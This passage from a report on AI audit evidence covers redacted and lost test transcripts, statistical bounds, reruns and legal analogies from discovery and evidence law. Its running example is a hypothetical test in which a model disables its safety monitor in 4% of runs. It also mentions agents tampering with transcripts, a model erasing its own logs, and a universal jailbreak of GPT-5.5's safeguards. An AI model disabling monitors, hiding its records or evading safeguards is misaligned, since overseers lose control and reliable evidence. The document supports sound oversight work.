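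3. **Describe what is gone.** The two sides agree on a public description of the missing passage. If they can't agree within five working days, the auditor prints a standard sentence stating that the developer removed material and that the two sides could not agree on how to describe it.
4. **Let a cleared third person read the original.** Both sides choose this reader before the audit. The reader should have no financial interest in the developer, its competitors or the auditor, and can work on the developer's premises if necessary.
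5. **State whether the conclusion depends on it.** The third person answers two questions in writing: does the ground fit the passage, and would any finding lose its support without it? The auditor publishes the answers without the secret itself.

Suppose the developer of the model in the sabotage test has given the auditor an internal training document. The auditor's draft report contains the 4.0% figure and a second finding, that the model probably stops the monitor because its training rewarded speed. The developer wants to cut the paragraph describing the training. The log entry might look like this.

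| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Passage | One paragraph on page 14, quoting the training document |
| Requested by | Name, position and date |
| Ground | Trade secret: the paragraph reveals how the developer scores speed in training |
| Expires | After 12 months, unless the developer renews the request with reasons |
| Public description | "A paragraph on how the developer rewarded fast work during training" |
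| Third person | Name, date of reading, and confirmation of having read the whole document |
| Does the ground fit? | Yes for the formula, no for the fact that training rewarded speed |
| Does a finding depend on it? | The 4.0% figure does not. The finding about the cause does |

Given the third person's answers, only the formula needs to be cut. The auditor can then publish both findings, noting that the one about the cause relies on a formula that readers can't see but an independent person has read. If the developer refuses to let a third person read the document, the auditor should still publish the 4.0% figure, withdraw the finding about the cause and report the refusal.

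## Challenging a finding whose evidence is missing

Losing a transcript hampers a reviewer much more than redacting it, because someone with clearance can still read a redacted passage. Suppose the auditor of the sabotage test reported that the model disabled its monitor in 40 of 1,000 runs, and a storage fault later destroyed 100 of the 1,000 transcripts. Of the 900 that remain, 36 show the sabotage. The developer disputes the reported rate of 4.0%, and a reviewer has to work out how much of the finding the remaining evidence supports.

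### The reviewer's procedure

1. Identify the exact finding, including the model version, safeguards, task and run numbers it covers.
2. Request the records by run number, and ask whoever holds them to stop deleting anything.
3. Establish which records are missing, when and why they disappeared, and who controlled them.
4. Look for substitutes, such as hashes, scores, billing records, staff notes and the developer's own copy.
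5. Rerun the test if the model still exists.
6. Ask the auditor to confirm the finding, narrow it, mark it as unverified or withdraw it.

Some disputes end at the first step because the two sides meant different things by the same claim. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" fails this test, and an auditor can establish that without examining any records.

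A reviewer should request the evidence before making any accusation. The US rule on research misconduct requires universities to secure the relevant records, whenever possible, before or when they notify the accused researcher (according to an unofficial copy on CustomsMobile). A reviewer of an AI audit can rarely seize records, but can ask for the full set of transcripts and its root hash before revealing which runs look doubtful.

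The pattern of a loss often indicates its cause. METR found that many of the agents in two batches, launched at different times, stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and it doesn't know why. A shared stopping time suggests an outage or a staff decision more than anything the individual agents did. Similarly, if the 100 lost transcripts were all on one failed disk, the reviewer should find out how the auditor had assigned runs to disks.

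Each substitute can fill only part of the gap.

| Substitute | What it adds about the 100 lost runs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | The files existed when the auditor sealed them, and any copy that turns up is genuine | What the files contained |
| Score list | The judge model marked four of them "sabotage" | Whether the marks were right |
| Server's log | When the monitor stopped in each run | What the model had read and reasoned |
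| Billing records | The runs took place and used a normal number of tokens | What the model did |
| Staff notes | What people saw in the runs they opened | Runs that nobody opened |
| Developer's copy | Everything, if its hashes match | Nothing, if it is complete |

Here the score list is strong evidence about the lost runs. If people have read all 900 surviving transcripts and agree with all the judge model's marks, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the judge is wrong in less than about 0.3% of such runs. The four marks among the lost runs are then probably right, and so is the total of 40. This assumes that the lost runs are similar to the surviving ones and that nobody has edited the list since the auditor sealed it.

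### What 900 transcripts can still support

If the score list is also missing, the reviewer has only the surviving runs. Suppose first that the loss was unrelated to what happened in the runs, for instance because the auditor had spread them across disks at random and one disk failed. The best estimate is then 36 in 900, which is still 4.0%, with a 95% interval of about 2.9% to 5.5%, hardly wider than the interval for all 1,000 runs.

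If the reviewer assumes nothing about the lost runs, the true count lies between 36 and 136, or 3.6% to 13.6%, by the same reasoning as for the 200 excluded runs earlier. In general, if *x* of the surviving runs show the behaviour and *m* of the original *n* runs are missing, the rate among the original runs lies between

*x*/*n* and (*x* + *m*)/*n*

The gap between the two limits is *m*/*n*, the share of runs lost. If an auditor loses a tenth of the transcripts, the gap is ten percentage points, whether the test had 1,000 runs or a million.

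These limits describe the 1,000 runs that took place. To estimate the model's underlying rate, which is what most readers care about, the reviewer also has to account for chance, which widens the range to about 2.6% to 15.9%.

The bounds damage some findings badly and leave others untouched.

| Finding | Sabotage among the 100 lost runs that would make it false | Survives with no assumptions? |
|---|---|---|
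| "The model disabled its monitor at least once" | No number could | Yes |
| "It did so in more than 3% of these runs" | No number could | Yes |
| "It did so in under 5%" | 14 | No |
| "It did so less often than the older model, at 6%" | 24 | No |
| "It did so in under 10%" | 64 | No |
| "It did so in under 15%" | More than 100 | Yes |
| "It did so in none of the runs at night" | 1, if it ran at night | No |

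For the findings that fail, the reviewer can use the middle column to decide what to investigate. "Under 5%" would be overturned only if the sabotage rate in the lost runs was at least 14%, three and a half times the rate in the surviving runs. If a random disk failure destroyed the lost runs, the chance of a rate that high is less than one in 10,000. But if the transcripts were lost because the server kept crashing, 14% is quite believable, since the model committed sabotage in 15% of the affected runs in the earlier example of restarts.

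The upper limit also depends on knowing that exactly 100 transcripts are missing. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) separates whether the evidence is enough to recompute a result from whether it covers every run. Zhu and Chang committed to a list of 30 simulated sales between AI agents before starting them, then removed evidence in different ways. When they withheld the final record of one sale, their checking software could no longer confirm that the set was complete. When they kept every record but withheld the private data inside, the set still passed as complete, but the software could no longer check the claims about profit. The software returned "inconclusive" in both cases.

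One operator controlled every role in this trial, so the trial didn't test how the system handles people who try to cheat each other. Still, a reviewer of the sabotage test would need the auditor's numbered list of runs to calculate any upper limit.

### Why one transcript can be enough

A single genuine transcript of the model disabling its monitor proves that it happened, whatever was in the other 999, but clean transcripts can't prove that it never happens, however many there are. If 100 of the 1,000 transcripts were lost at random and none of the remaining 900 showed the model deleting the monitor's settings file, the reviewer could be 95% confident that the model does this in less than about 0.33% of runs. If all 1,000 were available and clean, that limit would fall only to 0.3%.

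Zhao's verdicts have the same asymmetry. One authenticated violation contradicts a claim that every action met a policy, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the records have to cover every action and show that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

When a violation consists of something that didn't happen, proving it requires a complete record. In Zhao's invented case, a firm states that a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the firm. The reviewer finds that an email with an attachment was delivered, but the server's log has no matching approval. This contradicts the firm's claim only if the log is complete for the period in which someone could have given approval. For another email, the firm had lost an hour of the log while moving its storage. The approval might have been in the missing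 part, so the verdict for that email is undecidable.

The sabotage test has the same problem. The command and the server's reply are enough to show that the model stopped the monitor, but the reviewer needs a complete record of what the model had read to show that it did so against instructions, because a harness fault might have dropped the instruction about the monitor.

Before relying on a single damning transcript, a reviewer should also confirm that it is genuine by matching it to the sealed hash and the server's log.

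### What a rerun can settle

A rerun can replace the lost transcripts as evidence of the rate, though it can't recreate them. If the auditor runs the test another 1,000 times on the same model with the same setup and finds 41 cases, the new runs alone give an interval of about 3.0% to 5.5%, with no missing transcripts to account for.

A rerun can differ somewhat from the original result without contradicting it. If the 900 surviving runs contain 36 cases, a rerun that finds anywhere from 25 to 59 cases in 1,000 is consistent with the same underlying rate. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that independent evaluators rerun 2% of submitted tests and flag any result outside the original's confidence interval. A flagged result justifies a closer look, but it isn't enough to reject the original finding. Both results vary by chance, so even if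 nothing has changed, a rerun of the same size will fall outside the original 95% interval about one time in six.

Small reruns that find nothing are even weaker evidence. If the true sabotage rate is 4%, a developer that repeats the test 20 times has a 44% chance of seeing none. It would need 74 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

A rerun on an updated model tests the new version, so it gives little evidence of whether the original finding was right. Even a cooperative retest can fail after an update. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem in what OpenAI had deployed. The jailbreak finding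 still stands for the version the institute tested.

If the developer has withdrawn the model, nobody can make new runs, but a reviewer can still regrade saved ones. Zhu and Chang did this with 792 records from experiments involving language models. Their software started from the offer each seller had made, repeated the buyer's choice and the scoring, and matched the original result every time. They don't claim that asking the model again would produce the same text. In the sabotage test, a reviewer can likewise check the scores of the 900 surviving runs without the model, but not the scores of the other 100.

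Restarting a model from the middle of a saved run requires more than the transcript. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, scored a small collection of existing agent records and found that none met the conditions for replaying a decision under changed circumstances. The collection is too small to represent the field, but an auditor who hopes to rely on replay should test it on one run before the originals are needed.

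A reviewer who fails to reproduce a finding should rule out chance, a changed model and a changed setup before deciding that the auditor was wrong. One such dispute concerns Google's search engine. In July 2026, Common Sense Media (2026), a child-safety organisation, rated the AI answers in Google Search an unacceptable risk to children after more than 2,600 test interactions. Google told PBS that it couldn't reproduce or verify many of the responses in the report (Grabenstein, 2026, *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds*).

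But the testers had also found that the same query regularly produced different answers. If a harmful answer appears once in 50 attempts on average, someone who tries ten times has about an 82% chance of not seeing it. Google's difficulty reproducing the responses is therefore weak evidence that they never appeared. It's a better reason to ask for dated captures of each response, with the account settings.

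Rates are easier to retest than individual answers, which vary. Common Sense Media reported that one of the two features missed 29% of explicit statements about suicide, and anyone with the same list of statements could check that figure. No joint retest appears to have happened. eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026) points out that the test didn't measure how often children meet harmful answers in practice, so even a perfect rerun wouldn't measure that.

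### Does "not documented" mean "not done"?

Auditors in many fields learn the saying that undocumented work was never done. Taken literally, it would make the sabotage finding worthless once the transcripts disappeared.

In 2003, the PCAOB proposed a rule for financial auditors that borrowed a "rebuttable presumption" from California law. If documentation didn't exist, the auditor would be presumed not to have done the work unless the auditor proved otherwise. Some commenters feared that courts and other regulators would adopt the presumption as a rule of evidence. Others noted that the PCAOB wouldn't accept a spoken explanation on its own, so an auditor with no documents might have no way to rebut the presumption. Auditors also objected that they couldn't write down every conversation.

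The PCAOB dropped the phrase in the final standard but kept most of the burden on auditors. It changed "should document" to "must document", and it treats missing documentation as a breach even if the auditor did the work. If someone later doubts that the work was done, the auditor has to prove it with "persuasive other evidence", and a spoken explanation alone still isn't enough. The PCAOB also accepted that auditors needn't record every conversation or passing conclusion.

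This position is sensible because it separates the auditor's failure to keep records, which is certain, from the question of whether the auditor did the work, which other evidence may answer. For the sabotage test, billing records and sealed hashes would be persuasive evidence that the 100 lost runs took place, but the auditor's memory of them would not. None of this evidence would prove what the model did in those runs, which is a separate question that the saying doesn't cover.

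The US rule on research misconduct, 42 CFR Part 93, has moved in a similar direction. It covers research supported by the US Public Health Service, so it doesn't govern most AI audits, but it deals directly with missing records. The 2005 version, in FindLaw's *Evidentiary standards*, treated destroyed, absent or unproduced records as evidence of misconduct if the researcher had acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly and had departed significantly from accepted practice. This included researchers who could have kept records but didn't.

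In 2023 the US health department proposed deleting the section on evidence because other parts of the rule covered the subject. According to HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), a number of people objected, and the department restored the section in a narrower form. The current text, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, names only two situations in which missing records are evidence of misconduct:

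- The researcher intentionally or knowingly destroyed records after learning of the allegations.
- The researcher claims to have the records but refuses to provide them.

The narrower version applies to allegations that an institution receives from 1 January 2026. Under both versions, the institution has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities and consider credible evidence of honest error. Missing records can strengthen the case but don't prove it on their own. The department also left institutions free to draw adverse conclusions in other circumstances.

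By analogy, an auditor whose disk failed would face no adverse inference, but one who deleted transcripts after the developer's challenge would. The current text handles carelessness poorly, because a researcher who never kept records falls outside both situations it names, while one who kept records and destroyed them after a challenge does not.

### The case for a harsh rule, and the case against

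The best argument for a harsh rule is that it makes people keep records. An auditor who faces no penalty for losing transcripts has little reason to pay for a second copy. A harsh rule also protects the developer, which can't defend itself against an accusation based on runs nobody can examine. And it is simple, so an auditor can't win a reviewer over with a plausible excuse, such as a broken disk.

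The argument against treating "not documented" as "not done" is that the auditor often doesn't control the records. Suppose an auditor reports sabotage in 4.0% of runs, but the transcripts exist only on the developer's servers, and the developer deletes the transcripts the next month. Under this rule, the deletion would invalidate the adverse finding. The more strictly a developer limits what auditors can take away, the easier it is for the developer to do this.

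An auditor who wants the benefit of the doubt about missing records should first have to show that the records once existed, for example with a root hash taken on site, notes that cite particular runs, or a written request that the developer acknowledged. A rule that always counted missing records against the developer would be no better than the reverse, because an auditor with a weak finding could then blame the developer for evidence that never existed.

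A fair inference therefore depends on who lost the records, why, and whom the loss helps.

| How the 100 transcripts disappeared | Fair inference about the 4.0% finding |
|---|---|
| The auditor's disk failed before any dispute, and a log made at the time shows it | Nothing about their contents. Report the estimate with the bounds |
| The auditor deleted them after the developer's challenge | Give the developer the benefit of the doubt, so count only the 36 surviving cases, and re-examine the auditor's other findings |
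| The developer deleted them on its normal schedule, before anyone asked for them | Nothing about their contents. Report the estimate with the bounds |
| The developer deleted them after a request to keep them | The developer can't argue that the lost runs would have lowered the rate |
| The developer had barred the auditor from taking copies and now refuses to open its own | The same |
| The model erased or cut off its own transcripts | The loss may be part of the behaviour. Report these runs separately and quote the upper limit |

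Who benefits from missing evidence can depend on the finding. A missing transcript makes "4.0% of runs" harder to defend, which helps the developer. But if the finding is "under 5%", the developer benefits when readers assume the lost runs were clean. A developer that deleted the 100 transcripts after being asked to keep them should lose the benefit of the doubt in both cases, and shouldn't be able to advertise the "under 5%" figure.

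Motive alone is weak evidence of concealment, because nearly every loss of records helps somebody. Suppose an honest developer loses records in 5% of audits, and a developer with something to hide does so in 50%. If the reviewer initially put the chance of concealment at 1%, the loss raises it to only about 9%. Deleting the records the day after a request to keep them would raise it much further, since honest developers hardly ever do that.

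Even proof that a developer deleted files in bad faith doesn't show what was in them. A developer might delete 100 transcripts to hide three of them. The reviewer can refuse to let the developer benefit from the deletion, but shouldn't report 13.6% as the likely rate, because the rate would be that high only if every lost run was sabotage.

### Grading what is left

At the end of the procedure, the auditor should give the finding one of four grades and publish it wherever the original figure appears.

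| Grade | When to use it | Wording for the sabotage test |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The surviving evidence or a matching rerun supports the whole finding | "4.0%, supported by a new set of 1,000 runs" |
| Narrowed | The evidence supports a weaker finding | "At least 36 of 1,000 runs" |
| Unverified | Nothing contradicts the finding, but nobody can now check it | "4.0% as first reported. The transcripts no longer exist" |
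| Withdrawn | The evidence contradicts the finding, or the auditor can't show that the work took place | "The auditor no longer stands by the 4.0% figure" |

Auditors need the "unverified" grade because without it they will tend to defend a finding they can't support, while critics treat the finding as refuted. Solozobov argues that tests with identical scores can rest on very different evidence, and wants "insufficient evidence" to be an acceptable result. Four sets of agent records that looked alike on the surface scored between 0.458 and 0.833, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how much of the needed evidence they held. Auditors who grade a finding unverified should also name what is missing, as Zhao requires for an undecidable verdict, so that anyone who later finds a copy knows it is useful.

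In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose "right-scaling" the claims in papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, according to who can see the evidence. A claim gets full support if the evidence is public, and strong but qualified support if only a confidential panel can see it. If nobody outside can see the evidence even in confidence, a paper may mention the claim as context but can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

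Discounting a finding when its evidence is missing works well for claims that a model is safe, because the people making them usually control the evidence and can choose to share it. It works less well for warnings, because it gives developers a reason to withhold the transcripts that support an auditor's warning. An unverified warning is still a good reason to run another test or demand the records, but it is a poor basis for a fine.

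### How real disputes have ended

In the best-documented disputes over AI test findings, one side did not share the evidence. Most of these disputes ended with both sides repeating their positions.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and reported in November that all four had provided information that could help plan an attack. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the GAO withheld its prompts and didn't say which chatbot produced which results. OpenAI objected that the GAO's report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators already knew or found elsewhere, an objection readers can't judge without the transcripts.

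OpenAI also took the requests behind 325 responses and reran them on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more of them. This result concerns a different model, and according to the GAO's report, nobody outside the company checked it. The GAO kept its finding. It had claimed only that the chatbots could provide such information, not how often they would, and a few genuine transcripts are enough to support that.

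Two of the companies removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and the GAO couldn't determine whether this was a safety measure or an error. If an auditor had kept no other record, the companies being tested would have deleted the only copy of that evidence. Little can fairly be inferred from the deletions, since a company may have good reason to delete attack plans from an account.

In October 2026, Common Sense Media had a second dispute, this time with OpenAI. Its testers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new ChatGPT accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. The accounts registered to their parents received only a handful of alerts. OpenAI replied that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete", according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert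 parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026).

Comparing when each conversation took place with when the controls on that account became active would settle most of this. OpenAI should have the activation times and is best placed to check them, so "may have" is a weak objection. Even if OpenAI is right, its objection is mainly about the alerts. The testers also found that many conversations that should have produced a referral to professional help didn't, and missing parental controls wouldn't obviously explain that. The head of the institute behind the tests said he hoped OpenAI would share its data, but neither side appears to have published the times.

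In an earlier dispute over Google's Gemini chatbot, Google complained that it couldn't review Common Sense Media's prompts and suggested that the testers might have used features unavailable to children. But it also acknowledged that some responses had failed and said it had added safeguards, as AiNews' *Google Gemini Rated High Risk for Kids and Teens* reports. Google thus partly confirmed the findings, and it probably had its own way to check them.

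In the copyright case *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors cited ChatGPT's answers in their complaint but withheld their other tests. OpenAI accused them of offering "cherry-picked results" and asked for all the tests. eDiscovery Today's *Prompts and Outputs Must Be Produced, Court Rules* (2024) reports that a magistrate judge agreed in June 2024, because OpenAI couldn't replicate the unfavourable results without the exact prompts.

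A more senior judge overturned that order in August. She reasoned that the prompts revealed how the authors' lawyers were thinking about the case, Bloomberg Law reports. The authors had to hand over the prompts and outputs behind the results they cited, but could keep the unfavourable ones secret, according to Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit*. The court in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic* relied on this decision when it rejected Anthropic's argument that music publishers' undisclosed prompts, outputs and settings were not protected from disclosure.

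OpenAI could try the cited prompts but couldn't learn how many other prompts had failed. If an auditor withholds unfavourable runs in the same way, a reviewer should narrow the finding to "the model can do this" and remove any claim about how often it does.

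## How audit disclosure differs from court procedure

The plaintiffs in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* could keep their unfavourable tests secret because a lawsuit lets each side prepare its case in private. An auditor cannot justify the same secrecy, since readers expect an audit report to cover the runs that weaken a finding as well as those that support it. But a party to a lawsuit faces an opponent who can demand documents and a judge who can enforce the demand, and most audits involve neither. This table compares audits with civil cases in US federal courts.

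| Point | Federal civil lawsuit | Third-party audit |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Court rules and the judge's orders | Mostly contract, sometimes a statute |
| When it begins | Preserving: when a party should expect a lawsuit. Producing: after the lawsuit starts | When the contract says, ideally before the first run |
| How much to produce | Anything relevant, unprivileged and proportionate | Whatever the two sides agreed |
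| Who settles disputes | A judge | The two sides, or a third person they chose |
| Protection for secrets | A court order limiting who may see them | Confidentiality terms and redaction |
| Testing of witnesses | Questioning under oath | Interviews, rereading and reruns |
| Standard of proof | Usually "more likely than not" | No common standard |
| Lost evidence | Remedies that depend on harm and intent | A disclosed gap and a weaker finding |

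### What each side must hand over

In discovery, each side of a lawsuit gets evidence from the other before trial. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party obtain any unprivileged material relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Proportionality depends on the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. The material doesn't have to be admissible at trial.

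Each side must hand over some information without being asked, including documents it may use to support its own case. It doesn't have to volunteer documents that hurt its case, so the opponent has to request those under Rule 34, which covers electronic records, and normally waits up to 30 days for a response.

Suppose a customer sues the developer because the model from the sabotage test switched off the customer's monitoring software. The customer requests every transcript in which the model had a chance to stop a monitor. The developer objects that it would have to search millions of runs. Under Rule 34, the developer must state whether it is withholding anything because of that objection. If the sides can't agree, the judge decides, and might order the developer to produce the 1,000 sabotage runs and a random sample of the rest. If the developer disobeys, the judge can treat the disputed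 facts as proven or decide the case against it.

When METR found that OpenAI had supplied too few transcripts, no judge could order OpenAI to supply more. METR measured the gap, and OpenAI chose to fill in more of it. If OpenAI had refused, METR could only have reported the refusal. An auditor who is refused one kind of access can sometimes negotiate for another. Goyal and colleagues simulated several audits, and in one that estimated how differently a model treated two groups, extra queries and computing power improved accuracy more than access to the model's internal workings did. An auditor denied that access could therefore ask for more queries, at least for that kind of question.

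Courts also have settled rules for handling secrets. Under Rule 26(c), a judge can issue a protective order that keeps a trade secret from the public or limits it to the opponent's lawyers and experts. A party that withholds a document as privileged must list it and describe it well enough for the opponent to assess the claim of privilege. The redaction log in an audit serves a similar purpose, but a developer that redacts too much usually faces no penalty unless the contract provides one.

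Finally, a party in litigation that learns its earlier answer was incomplete has to correct it. If Anthropic had told a court in July 2026 that there were three incidents, it would have had to report the fourth after finding it in August. An audit contract can include the same duty with little extra work.

### Evidence that favours the other side

Prosecutors have a duty that civil litigants lack. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process if they withhold, even in good faith, evidence that is favourable to the defendant and material to guilt or punishment. John Brady had admitted taking part in a murder but said his companion did the killing, and prosecutors withheld a statement in which the companion admitted it. Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the outcome. Later cases also made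 prosecutors responsible for finding out what favourable evidence the police know about.

The *Brady* duty exists partly because the state controls most of the evidence. In an audit, the developer often controls most of the evidence, even though it is the party being examined. An audit version of the duty therefore has to bind both sides. The auditor should show the developer any runs that weaken an adverse finding, and a developer that argues its model is safe should show the auditor any incidents that weaken that argument.

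*Brady*'s weakness is that prosecutors decide what evidence is material, and a defendant who never learns of a document can't challenge that decision. A developer deciding what to show an auditor could also leave out material evidence, by mistake or on purpose. An audit contract would do better to require the developer to disclose all contrary evidence on a stated subject, such as every known case in which the model interfered with a monitor, and let the auditor judge how much each case matters.

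### When a party loses evidence

Rule 37(e) covers lost electronic records that a party should have preserved because it expected a lawsuit or was already in one. According to Justia's text of *MB Realty Group, Inc. et al v. Gaston County Board of Education*, the rule applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the records and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice".

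The court may impose the harshest measures only if the party that lost the records intended to keep its opponent from using them in the lawsuit, which Allman (2024) calls a requirement of specific intent. If so, the court may presume that the records were unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or end the case. Before the rule took effect in December 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether carelessness was enough, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*. The change didn't affect physical evidence, so in some courts a party may face harsher measures for carelessly losing a paper notebook than for carelessly losing electronic transcripts.

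Suppose the developer receives a letter on 1 March in which the customer threatens to sue. Nobody turns off automatic deletion, and on 10 March it destroys 100 of the sabotage transcripts. If the developer was only careless, the judge could let the customer tell the jury about the loss, but couldn't tell the jury to assume that the transcripts showed sabotage. The judge could give that instruction if an executive had ordered the deletion to keep the transcripts from the customer.

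Criminal law has a similar limit for lost evidence. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police had failed to refrigerate clothing that might have identified the man who assaulted a child. The Supreme Court held that failing to preserve evidence that is only potentially useful doesn't violate due process unless the police acted in bad faith. Larry Youngblood's conviction stood until 2000, when newer DNA tests on other evidence cleared him.

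Good faith matters under *Youngblood* but not under *Brady* because nobody knows what lost evidence would have shown, whereas withheld evidence can still be examined to see what the jury missed. *Youngblood* and Rule 37(e) mainly address who is to blame for a loss. They are a poor guide to how much confidence an audit finding deserves, because an innocent loss can hide as much as a deliberate one.

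### Experts, summaries and AI-made evidence

If the auditor of the sabotage test testified as the customer's paid expert, the customer would normally have to hand over the auditor's written report at least 90 days before trial. Under Rule 26, the report must contain all the auditor's opinions and the reasons for them, the facts or data the auditor considered, and any exhibits. It must also list the auditor's qualifications, pay, and any court testimony from the previous four years, which is more than most audit reports disclose about the auditor.

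The judge then decides whether the jury should hear the opinion. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which the U.S. House of Representatives publishes in an official edition, requires the side offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions:

- It will help the judge or jury.
- It rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
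- It applies them reliably to the case.

An auditor whose judge model mistook memory failures for sabotage would have trouble with the last condition, even if the test was well designed.

Rule 705 allows an expert to give an opinion without first presenting the underlying data, much as an audit report can start with its conclusion. But the opposing lawyer can demand the data during cross-examination, while the reader of an audit report may have nobody to ask for it.

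*Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content* allows a party to use a summary or calculation in place of voluminous records, but the party must make the originals or duplicates available for the other side to examine or copy. The count of 40 marks in 1,000 runs could qualify as a summary of the transcripts. Whether the 40 marks are correct is a matter of judgement, so the party would probably need an expert as well.

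Cross-examination, the usual remedy for an unreliable statement in court, doesn't work on an AI system such as a judge model. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains why this worries the judges and lawyers who draft the federal evidence rules. Rule 702 applies if an expert relies on the system's output, but it doesn't clearly apply if the witness merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works.

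The committee's proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the conditions of Rule 702 to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The committee published a version for comment in August 2025. Groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union replied that courts already face the problem, especially in criminal cases, while a few commenters saw no problem yet. In May 2026, the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now. Its redraft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but allow other proof in exceptional circumstances. A party would also have to notify its opponent in advance.

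Rule 707 isn't in force and may never be. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reported that experts at a hearing on 15 October struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by November officials were slowly moving toward shelving the wider project.

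Auditors can test a judge model's reliability without waiting for the rule. Furman notes that some commenters wanted courts to accept unbiased validation tests as proof that an AI system is reliable. For a judge model, that means comparing its marks with marks given by people who haven't seen the model's. A reviewer can also do something close to cross-examination by giving the judge model the same transcript with the server's log added and checking whether its mark changes.

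### Evidence that officials considered but didn't rely on

A lawsuit over an Army contract provided a useful test of what belongs in a record. TRAX International sued after losing the contract, worth roughly $450 million, to Southwest Range Services. According to Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (2026), TRAX alleged that the Army had used an AI tool that hallucinated and made TRAX's bid look weaker than its rival's.

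The National Law Review describes *TRAX International Corp. v. United States*, which the Court of Federal Claims publicly reissued on 22 September 2026. An Army analyst had tested an AI platform called FAST TRACK by having it evaluate three real proposals. The government first told the court that the evaluation board had seen only one of the AI reports and had found it "not useable". Later declarations showed that the other two had gone to the contracting officer and two board members.

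The court ordered all three reports into the administrative record, the set of materials that judges use to review an agency's decision. It did so because the reports directly concerned the competing proposals, the Army had probably generated them while it was still making its decision, and officials had looked at them. The officials had considered the reports whether or not they found them reliable.

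With the reports in the record, the court could compare them with the Army's official evaluations. Several passages about the third bidder matched the AI report almost sentence for sentence. But the evaluations of TRAX and Southwest Range Services overlapped little with the AI reports, and TRAX couldn't trace any actual error to AI. The court therefore refused to reduce its deference to the Army's findings. Disclosure was worthwhile because it showed that the evidence TRAX had won access to didn't prove its allegation.

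Courts require paid experts to disclose the facts and data they considered, even if they didn't rely on them. There is a strong argument that auditors should meet the same test, because an auditor who has to disclose only what supports the final conclusion can decide afterwards what counted as support. For example, METR's estimates of how many agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts ranged from 20% to around 50%, depending on the criteria. If METR had to disclose only what it relied on, it could have left out all the criteria except those behind its final figure. Under the courts' test, it would have to disclose the earlier criteria too.

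AI analysts make it less clear what an auditor has considered. An AI analyst might read 1,000 transcripts and show a person only ten. In *TRAX* the reports had reached human officials, so the court didn't have to decide a case like this. For an audit, it is safer to count all 1,000 as considered, because the AI analyst's decision to pass over 990 of them shaped the finding.

The *TRAX* test can also discourage people from looking at evidence, because it doesn't cover evidence that nobody examined. An official who suspects that a report will be awkward can avoid opening it, and an auditor can avoid running a check for the same reason. The test also doesn't cover evidence that a developer never supplied, and the ruling doesn't require agencies to keep every AI analysis they generate.

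Auditors should therefore adopt the test for what they keep and what they show to a cleared reviewer, but not for what they publish. The test could be even more useful for deciding what to request from developers. An auditor could ask for every safety assessment that reached the people who approved a model's release, including any those people say they ignored. This request is narrow enough for the developer to find the assessments, and the developer couldn't withhold one by calling it experimental.

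Courts can also reject a decision because its record has too little detail. *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the Court of Federal Claims blocked a different Army order after finding that the Army hadn't explained its technical evaluation well enough for a judge to review it. An AI developer, by contrast, can usually release its model no matter how little the audit file contains.

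### Who has to prove what

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue for borrowing another idea from the law, the presumption. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test, which starts from a default assumption and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Whoever wants to overturn the default bears the burden of proof.

The default assumption can reverse an audit's result. Suppose a rule allows a model to commit sabotage in at most 5% of runs, and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the default.

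| Default | Cases in 1,000 runs needed to overturn it | Result with 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| The model complies | 63 or more | Passes |
| The model doesn't comply | 38 or fewer | Fails |

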